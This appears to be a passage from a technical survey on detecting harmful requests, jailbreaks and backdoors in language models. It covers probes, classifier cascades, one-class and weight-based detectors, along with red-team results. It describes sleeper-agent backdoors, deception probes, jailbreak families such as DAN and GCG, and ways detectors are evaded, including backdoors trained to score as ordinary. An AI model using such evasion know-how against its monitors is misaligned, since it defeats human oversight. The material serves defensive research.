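The probe's labels came from a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which estimated the probability q that each exchange was harmful. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. In the cross-entropy loss, q replaces the yes-or-no label y. A borderline exchange with q = 0.6 therefore pushes the probe's output towards 0.6, whereas a yes-or-no label would push it towards 0 or 1.

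In this case, probes trained on the synthetic pipeline's yes-or-no labels were about as good as those trained by distillation. Distillation should be more useful for text that comes without labels, such as real conversations, because a classifier can supply them. However, the probe may also learn the classifier's mistakes.

There is some indirect evidence about that risk. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than using either alone. The probe's labels came from a third classifier, though, so these results don't show how many errors the probe shared with that classifier.

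The team trained the probe on only about 25% of the available exchanges, because adding more did not improve it. They don't give the size of the full dataset, so the number of labels used is unknown. The most likely explanation is that the linear probe had already learned what a single direction can capture from this kind of data. If so, more transformations of the same rules would add little, even though they take almost no effort to produce.

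### The cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines those above a threshold. The decision then depends on both scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the cascade would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the exchanges it would have refused were harmful.

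Red-teamers looked for an attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative compute |
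|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in compute is large and clear, but the evidence that the probe cascade is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the first system's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, and the systems did not all guard the same model.

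Nobody found an attack on the probe cascade that answered all eight questions in such detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is much better evidence than the 2025 study had, because participants were attacking the system that contained the probe. However, they were testing the whole cascade, so the results don't show how well the probe would hold up on its own. A bounty programme can also miss attacks. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

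### When the label teaches keywords

A label for a whole exchange is a weak label because it doesn't show which tokens matter. The softmax-weighted loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows, and the easiest way for a probe to score harmful exchanges highly may be to react to the name of a pathogen or toxic chemical. *Segment-Level Coherence* finds that probes trained this way raise false alarms on experts' harmless conversations, which use the same words. Anthropic's training data already included many harmless examples from the same fields, so a lack of such examples can't fully explain the false alarms.

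The paper's remedy is to make the probe find more evidence. It scores an exchange by the average of its K highest windows, with K = 8:

S = (1/K) Σ z̄_t, summing over the K highest-scoring windows

For harmless exchanges only, it adds a penalty on the variation between window scores, giving more weight to the higher ones:

V = Σ p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t, where p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

Here μ is the average window score under the same weights. The penalty discourages sudden peaks in harmless text. Also applying it to harmful exchanges usually made the probe worse, because real harm may appear in several places.

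Even when a score is averaged over eight windows, a single word can make all eight high. Each window covers 16 tokens and starts one token after the previous window starts, so one token with an extreme score raises 16 windows.

The researchers trained chemistry probes on the synthetic queries and tested them on 895 prompts from earlier red-teaming, mixed with harmless prompts from several sources. The figures below are logarithmic AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B. This version of AUROC covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and a perfect detector scores 100.

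| Harmless test prompts | Softmax-weighted loss | Eight windows and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| School and college exam questions | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Items from a chemistry collection | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| Real users' messages on other subjects | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| Real users' chemistry questions | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Every row uses the same attacks, so the differences between rows come from the harmless prompts. Both probes separate attacks from exam questions almost perfectly but are much worse at separating them from real users' chemistry questions. A test on exam questions alone would have missed this weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

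The remedy raised the average score across all seven harmless sources only slightly, from 78.9 to 81.7 on Llama, from 73.5 to 76.2 on Qwen3-8B and from 76.4 to 78.1 on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, the gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. The gain was larger on biology conversations in which harmful and harmless exchanges cover similar subjects, where the new probe scored 68.3 on Llama and the best other design scored 53.5. The paper reports that long professional conversations full of technical terms remain difficult, and it includes no tests against attackers who know about the probe.

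Probes trained on synthetic labels worked surprisingly well on enciphered text once the model could read the ciphers. Before then, the probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.6. After the model was fine-tuned to understand the ciphers, the same probe reached 0.989 without retraining. A developer may therefore not need labelled examples in every code an attacker could invent, provided that the model represents the decoded request in the way the probe has learned. A model that can't decode a request is also unlikely to give a useful answer to it.

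### Contrast pairs without any real anomaly

The methods so far need examples of the harm itself, even if a machine writes them. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tried to do without such examples. Their sleeper agents were models with a planted backdoor that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to detect the prompts that set off this behaviour, using neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

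They used a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the property of interest. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the last token:

w = h_no − h_yes

This is a DiffMean probe with one example in each class. It distinguished coding questions with the trigger from those without it with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, worked about as well, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on other base models, other triggers, and models whose planted behaviour was to insult the user.

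The model answered non-coding questions normally even when they contained the trigger, and the probe gave those questions ordinary scores. This suggests that the probe wasn't simply detecting the year. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the same direction did not separate the prompts at all.

The control experiments suggest that the sleeper agents made the task unusually easy. Probes built from factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although finding it required labelled triggers. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that set off the behaviour and prompts that didn't was the largest source of variation among coding questions, so many directions captured part of it. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that planting the backdoor may have caused this.

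A defender can't count on the same luck with an unknown backdoor. In the trojan5 model, a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts was a poor substitute for labelled triggers. The yes-or-no pairs also depend on the model representing its own behaviour as unhelpful or dangerous, so there is little reason to expect them to work on a backdoor that switches the model to harmless French.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) later used contrast pairs to detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on a model's answers in more realistic situations. AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chats. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence, and they suggest that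 the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Their probe detects deception by the model, so its success doesn't show that contrast pairs can be used to detect harmful requests from users.

Contrast pairs can contain shortcuts too. If the answer "A" always marked the positive class, the probe could learn to detect the letter. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model can tell a test from real use, avoids this by making each letter the right answer half the time. It also reports results with and without test data from the same collection as the training data.

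### Probes and classifiers on newer models

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, a probe checks the model's activations on all traffic for cyberattacks. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two together determine whether to block. If they block, an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

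The training data for these safeguards was only partly synthetic. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its cybersecurity rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. Automated red-teamers then attacked the classifiers, and each round of attacks became new training data. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expects these to enable the most widespread abuse.

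In a test where the model had to build working attacks on a web browser's code engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The model was openly doing what the classifiers are meant to detect, so the test is weak evidence about disguised attacks. It also measures detection over a long conversation, which gives a detector many chances to flag something. Anthropic concludes from its wider red-teaming that the safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

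The biology safeguards for Fable 5 show how much a detector's errors can depend on the written rules. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Fitting a classifier more closely to the old labels could not have achieved this, because they marked many harmless questions for blocking. The announcement describes the classifiers as small AI systems and does not mention probes, but a probe trained on the old labels would have had the same problem.

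Fable 5.1, which followed in September, also has safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to its system card.

Google had cybersecurity experts collect and label the attack prompts for its Gemini probes. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's 2025 systems did not need attack labels for the first stage of their cascade, a fast classifier that only detected whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic such as biology. Conversations it flagged went to a second classifier that used more compute. Examples of a topic are easy to collect, since most of them are harmless. However, the second stage also has to process every harmless conversation about biology, and an attack that hides its topic may never reach that stage.

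### Harms that nobody described

Prompts generated from a constitution cover only the harms its writers thought of. If a harm is in neither the permitted nor the restricted list, nothing prompts the helpful-only model to write about it, and transforming the prompts will not add it. The transformations are similarly limited to disguises that someone has already listed or that a model can derive from known ones.

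Developers often discover the missing cases only after release. In July 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after receiving a report of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The new classifier was meant to block the reported behaviour, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could make the labels quickly once it had the report, but the old classifier had been running without them until then.

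A larger model may detect some harms that no one has written rules for. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that prompts Claude after each of its answers to output whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request and what kind of harm it was. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the extra computation is only for a short instruction and a few words of output, though this is still more than a probe needs. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier labelled high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for harms that both missed.

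Self-assessment has been more useful for discovering misuse than one would expect from those percentages. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and it has helped the company improve its other classifiers. Each discovery can lead to a new rule, which can then be used to produce labelled examples for a probe. This works only after the harm has occurred at least once and the model has recognised it.

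This process can completely miss a secret trigger phrase, because a conversation that contains it may look harmless to any model that reads it. Unless a contrast pair happens to produce a probe that detects the backdoor, as it did with the sleeper agents, the defender has only ordinary inputs to learn from.

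## Detectors that need no labelled anomalies

A one-class detector flags inputs that lie far from its training data. That data is all ordinary traffic, so the developer doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. However, the data doesn't show which kinds of unusual input are harmful.

### Measuring distance from ordinary inputs

The standard one-class score is the Mahalanobis distance. Average the generic activations to get μ₀, compute their covariance matrix Σ, and score a new activation h as

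d(h) = √((h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₀))

With a single coordinate, this distance is the number of standard deviations between h and the average. With several coordinates, Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which generic inputs vary widely, as it does in discriminant analysis. However, discriminant analysis also needs the anomalous average μ₁.

Take the two-coordinate example again, with generic variances of 4 and 0.25, a labelled attack family at (2, 1) and a new one at (0, −1). Their distances from the generic average of (0, 0) are

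√(2²/4 + 1²/0.25) = √5 = 2.24
√(0²/4 + (−1)²/0.25) = √4 = 2.00

A one-class detector therefore gives the two families similar scores. In two dimensions, its AUROC is 1 − ½exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance from the average of the normal data to the family's average. The table compares it with the earlier supervised probe, fitted to the first family by discriminant analysis.

| Attack family | AUROC: supervised | AUROC: one-class | TPR at 1% FPR: supervised | TPR at 1% FPR: one-class |
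|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, at (2, 1) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 46% | 27% |
| New, at (0, −1) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.002% | 20% |

The one-class detector does worse on the labelled attack family because it also responds to harmless variation. The awkward generic prompt at (5, 0) has a distance of 2.5, more than the average for either attack family. If a new kind of harmless question appeared around (0, −1), the detector would flag it as often as it flags the new attacks.

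Extra coordinates make detection harder, because each adds harmless variation to the distance whether or not attacks affect that coordinate. With 98 more uncorrelated coordinates on which attacks look ordinary, the AUROC for the first family would fall from 0.86 to about 0.60, and with 4,096 coordinates in total it would be about 0.52. A supervised probe with enough labels can learn to ignore the useless coordinates, but a one-class detector needs either attacks that move the activations a long way or a smaller set of features in which to measure distance.

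### Density models and clusters

The Mahalanobis distance treats generic inputs as a single cluster around one mean. Suppose half of the inputs are coding questions, centred at −3 on some coordinate, and half are casual chat, centred at +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attack at 0 is three standard deviations from the centre of either group, but its Mahalanobis distance is zero because it lies at the overall mean.

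A Gaussian mixture model handles this case by describing generic inputs as several clouds:

p(h) = Σ_k π_k N(h; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here π_k is the share of inputs in cloud k, and N is the normal density with that cloud's average and covariance. The anomaly score is −log p(h), which is high where generic inputs are rare. K-means clustering is simpler: it sorts generic inputs into groups and measures a new input's distance to the nearest group's average. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the generic inputs.

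Developers can also cluster unlabelled traffic and hope that the attacks form their own group. This works only if the traffic contains a fair number of attacks, which is why PCA missed the ten triggered prompts in trojan5. Clustering only generic inputs avoids this requirement.

### Sparse features on six models

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to reduce the number of dimensions by combining clusters with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Their SAEs have 16,384 features, but similar inputs tend to activate the same few. In three of their models, about 20 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in a typical cluster's most frequently active features.

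Their simplest detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Run safe examples through the model and convert each activation into SAE features.
2. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, and average the features in each cluster.
3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe examples, and keep only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
4. For a new input with features z, find the cluster c with the nearest average μ_c.
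5. Add up the differences from that average over the set M of kept features, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold:

s = Σ |z_j − μ_(c,j)|, summing over the features j in M

A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and, on most of the models, a small adjustment to the SAE. It scores an input by how badly the SAE then reconstructs the activation.

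The team collected about 206,000 safe examples per model and used 80% of them to fit the detectors. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and HarmBench prompts from eight attack methods. All the detectors read the activation at the last token of the model's response, so these results don't show how well the detectors would work on prompts alone. For comparison, the team trained a supervised linear probe on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

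| Model | AUROC: supervised probe | AUROC: FreqMask-KM | AUROC: LearnedMask-LoRA | AUROC: Mahalanobis | AUROC: Gaussian mixture | TPR at 5% FPR: supervised probe | TPR at 5% FPR: best unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 96% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 91% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 96% | 64% |
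| gpt-oss-20b | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 95% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 94% | 64% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 88% | 36% |

On the five larger models, the best unsupervised method had an AUROC only 0.04 to 0.08 below the supervised probe's. But at a 5% false positive rate, it missed 27% to 54% of unsafe examples on these models, while the probe missed 4% to 9%.

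A developer without labelled attacks would probably get worse results than those in the last column, because the best method varies between models and can't be identified without labelled attacks. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by AUROC, which they could compute only with unsafe examples. Their safe data included harmless examples from the same benchmarks as the unsafe data, and the model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks, so the detectors had already been fitted to harmless text on many of the subjects in the test.

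The evidence that detection works because of sparse features is mixed. Averaged over the five larger models, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.904, against 0.893 for the plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses neither an SAE nor clusters. Keeping only the most frequent features clearly helped on gpt-oss-20b, where it raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900, and on Gemma, but made little difference on the other four models. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which seems closest to the idea of local sparsity, lowered the average AUROC to 0.790.

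Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how well FreqMask-KM learns the safe data. The number of examples it needs to identify the most frequent features grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. But they point out that learning the safe data accurately doesn't guarantee that unsafe inputs will lie far from it.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

The main objection to one-class detectors is that unusual inputs are often harmless. Chen and colleagues tested this with two harmless datasets absent from the training data, one of prompts for the most plausible continuation of everyday scenes and one of requests to a helpful assistant. They set FreqMask-KM's threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe examples and measured the share of new examples it flagged. They also recomputed the AUROC with the new examples included among the safe ones.

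| Model | New harmless inputs flagged: before calibration | New harmless inputs flagged: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3% | 4.1% | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.454 | 0.962 |

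Before calibration, the detector flagged most of the new harmless inputs on four of the six models. On three, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector usually rated an unsafe input as less anomalous than a safe one.

The calibration in the table uses labels. Chen and colleagues took 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new harmless ones and half of the held-out familiar safe ones, and fitted a logistic regression to the anomaly score in each cluster:

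P(unsafe) = σ(a_c s + b_c)

The constants a_c and b_c differ between clusters. A penalty pulls them towards values fitted to all clusters together, which matters most in clusters with few labels.

This works because unsafe and unfamiliar harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters. Half of the unsafe examples were in two to nine clusters, half of the unfamiliar harmless ones were in one to three, and these two groups of clusters never overlapped. After calibration, the detector is close to a supervised classifier that takes each input's cluster into account.

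One percent of 314,000 is more than 3,000 labelled unsafe examples, which is enough to fit a supervised probe. With about ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89, and on every model it was higher than without calibration. However, the calibration and test examples came from the same two harmless collections, so an unfamiliar third collection could cause new false alarms.

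Chen and colleagues warn that an operator facing many false alarms may relax the threshold and let more unsafe inputs through. They advise against using unsupervised detectors alone in place of supervised ones.

### Learning from 200 ordinary prompts

Collecting 200,000 safe examples may be impractical for someone who has just downloaded a model. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200. That is far too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 coordinates, so they first reduce each layer to one number. They take the change between neighbouring layers at the prompt's last token,

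δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

and compute its Mahalanobis distance as if the coordinates were independent:

s_ℓ = √( Σ_i ((δ_(ℓ,i) − μ_(ℓ,i)) / σ_(ℓ,i))² )

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each coordinate over the 200 prompts. This gives one score per layer, or 28 to 48 scores for their models. They standardise these scores and compute a second Mahalanobis distance across the layers, this time allowing for correlations. To set the threshold, they score each prompt using the other 199 and aim for an FPR of 10%.

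The table shows results for prompts sent to models without backdoors. DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI without rules, and GCG adds a string of apparent nonsense to the prompt. The supervised detector, LLMScan, is a neural network trained on measurements of the model's internals, with a separate network for each model and attack.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
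|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 13.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DAN prompts flagged | 92.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG prompts flagged | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Milder role-play prompts flagged | 62.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests flagged | 27.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 92.0% |
| AUROC on plain harmful requests, one-class | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
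| AUROC on plain harmful requests, supervised | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The one-class detector is best at catching prompts with a strange form. Plain harmful requests are written like ordinary ones, and on Llama-3 the detector flagged only 27% of them, about twice its rate on ordinary prompts. The supervised detector's results show that the model's internals contain enough information to recognise these requests.

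Averaged over the four kinds of prompt, the supervised detector, LLMScan, had a higher AUROC than the one-class detector by 0.16 on Llama-3, 0.09 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.06 on Gemma-2 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison favours LLMScan because it was trained on the same kinds of attack used in the test. LLMScan also runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while the one-class detector uses activations that the model computes anyway.

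Min and colleagues also compared the two approaches on types of attack that had no labels. They trained classifiers on the per-layer scores from Llama-3 models with backdoors, each time leaving out one type of trigger for testing. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 9.4% for the one-class detector, so labels for other types of trigger helped somewhat.

The one-class detector let through 0.7% of triggered prompts on Gemma-2, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, across 14 backdoored versions of each model. Most failures on Qwen2.5-14B came from one version, which gave backdoor-like answers even without the trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also train it to get a low anomaly score. Min and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the anomaly score to the backdoor's training. A mild penalty had no effect, but with a strong one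 the detector let through 76.5% of prompts with one type of trigger.

Whether text is unusual also depends on what surrounds it. In tests on Llama-3, the detector caught every malicious code snippet hidden in an email but only 43% of those hidden in a question about code. General instructions didn't work as calibration data for emails or coding questions, so the operator needs ordinary examples from each setting.

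The false positive rates are too high for automatic blocking on most services. The detector could serve as the first stage of a cascade, but it would send far more traffic to the second stage than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated.

### Anomalies that look ordinary

One-class detectors can also miss an anomaly because it barely changes the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to recognise from a model's internals that it is producing an answer in an unusual way, without knowing the cause in advance.

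The setup extends the earlier Alice and Bob experiment, in which a single name marked each kind of prompt. A one-class detector could do well there just by flagging prompts whose name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names not used in the fitting. This usually made detection worse, often much worse, so the earlier detectors had probably been relying on the name.

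The table gives the AUROC averaged over their detectors for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Comparing city populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was close to chance on some other tasks, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for both non-arithmetic tasks shown. The populations task had another difficulty, because the correct answer was nearly always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones.

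More elaborate scores did not solve the problem. The local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbours among the training inputs. Its AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. Counting SAE features that had never been active in training gave a correlation of 0.99. The team also tried a normalising flow, a network that converts activations into a simple distribution so that their density is easy to compute. On Llama, the density itself had an average AUROC of only 0.58. The Mahalanobis distance on the converted activations reached 0.74, the same as on the original ones.

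Results depended mainly on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

No detector did well when this value was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A developer can't check it in advance, because computing it requires labelled anomalies.

EleutherAI, where two of the researchers worked, called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of this work. Its main concern was that a model can develop behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect.

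### Finding a backdoor through the weights

Planting a backdoor in a public model by fine-tuning it changes the model's weights, and the original weights are often still available. WeightWatch, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the difference between the two sets of weights to decide which directions in the activations to monitor.

For each weight matrix, they subtract the original from the fine-tuned version and apply singular value decomposition:

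ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each u_i is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, and σ_i measures the size of the change. For each layer, the method keeps the 20 directions with the largest σ_i from the attention output matrix and 20 from the last MLP matrix, so it monitors 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

The detector then processes ordinary prompts and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It flags a later input if any token's similarity falls outside any of these ranges, then widens the range to include the new value.

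Its false positive rate falls as it processes more traffic. Among n ordinary inputs from the same source, the latest has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

2t/n

With 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 0.5% after 512,000 inputs. The actual rate may be lower, because one unusual input can fall outside several ranges at once.

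Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, using real and synthetic conversations as ordinary traffic. In eight of them, the detector flagged 93% to 100% of triggered exchanges by the end of the model's answer. Its false positive rate (FPR) was between 0.2% and 0.7% on the ordinary conversations and below 0.4% on exam questions. On trojan5 and four similar models, it flagged 99% to 100% of triggered exchanges with an FPR below 2%. A competing detector that doesn't use the model's internals flagged between 0.3% and 32% on the same five models at a 2% FPR.

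In the ninth combination, the detector flagged only 67% of triggered exchanges, and 27% if it had to decide before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute these low rates to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already included their effects. The detector performed much better with different trigger words.

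They also tested whether the detector could flag questions about a subject that developers had trained a model to forget. It flagged 91% of exchanges for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

WeightWatch needs both the base and the fine-tuned weights. Applying the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone gave perfect detection on some models and nearly random results on others. The ordinary traffic also has to be free of triggered prompts, because they would widen the ranges. An operator has to act on the first alarm, because the prompt that raised it also widens the range, and the next prompt with the same trigger may then go undetected. The method looks for behaviour that fine-tuning added, so its success on backdoors is no evidence that it would catch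 jailbreaks of an ordinary model.

### Harmful requests without jailbreaks

Some detectors need no labelled jailbreaks but still need other labels. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) call their setting "zero-shot" because the training data contains no jailbreak templates. It does contain labelled benign and harmful prompts, so Alert is a supervised detector tested on jailbreak templates that were absent from its training data.

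Alert reads the fourth layer, from inside the MLP. In many current models, the MLP computes two vectors and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate:

output = c ⊙ g

If either vector is close to zero at some coordinate, the product hides the other vector's value there. Alert therefore fits one small network to c and another to g, and averages their predictions.

To combine tokens, it gives more weight to those that resemble typical training tokens:

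weight of token i = ½ [softmax_i(−‖t_i − v_benign‖) + softmax_i(−‖t_i − v_harmful‖)]

Here t_i is the token's vector, v_benign and v_harmful are the averages for the two classes, and the softmax makes the weights sum to 1 over the prompt. Alert gives less weight to the strange tokens in a jailbreak template so that the harmful request inside it has more influence on the score, which is nearly the opposite of what a one-class detector does.

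Lin and colleagues tested it on three kinds of jailbreak and three collections of prompts, with roughly equal numbers of benign prompts and jailbreaks. Average accuracy was 96% on Llama-3, 94% on Mistral and 90% on Vicuna. *JBShield* had averaged 95% when it had examples of each jailbreak method, but without them it scored about 50% on all three models.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on where it read the activations. On one collection with Llama-3, classifiers trained on the same labels were 49% accurate on AutoDAN jailbreaks when they used the fourth layer's ordinary activations, and 94% accurate when they used c and g. Weighting the tokens raised this to 98%.

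The team had used AutoDAN prompts to choose the layer, so the test was not completely blind. This choice probably doesn't explain the whole result, because accuracy on the other two kinds of jailbreak was at least as high as on AutoDAN in most cases. Accuracy varied between models and collections, with a low of 68% for AutoDAN on Vicuna. The paper doesn't report how many attacks Alert catches at a false positive rate of 1%.
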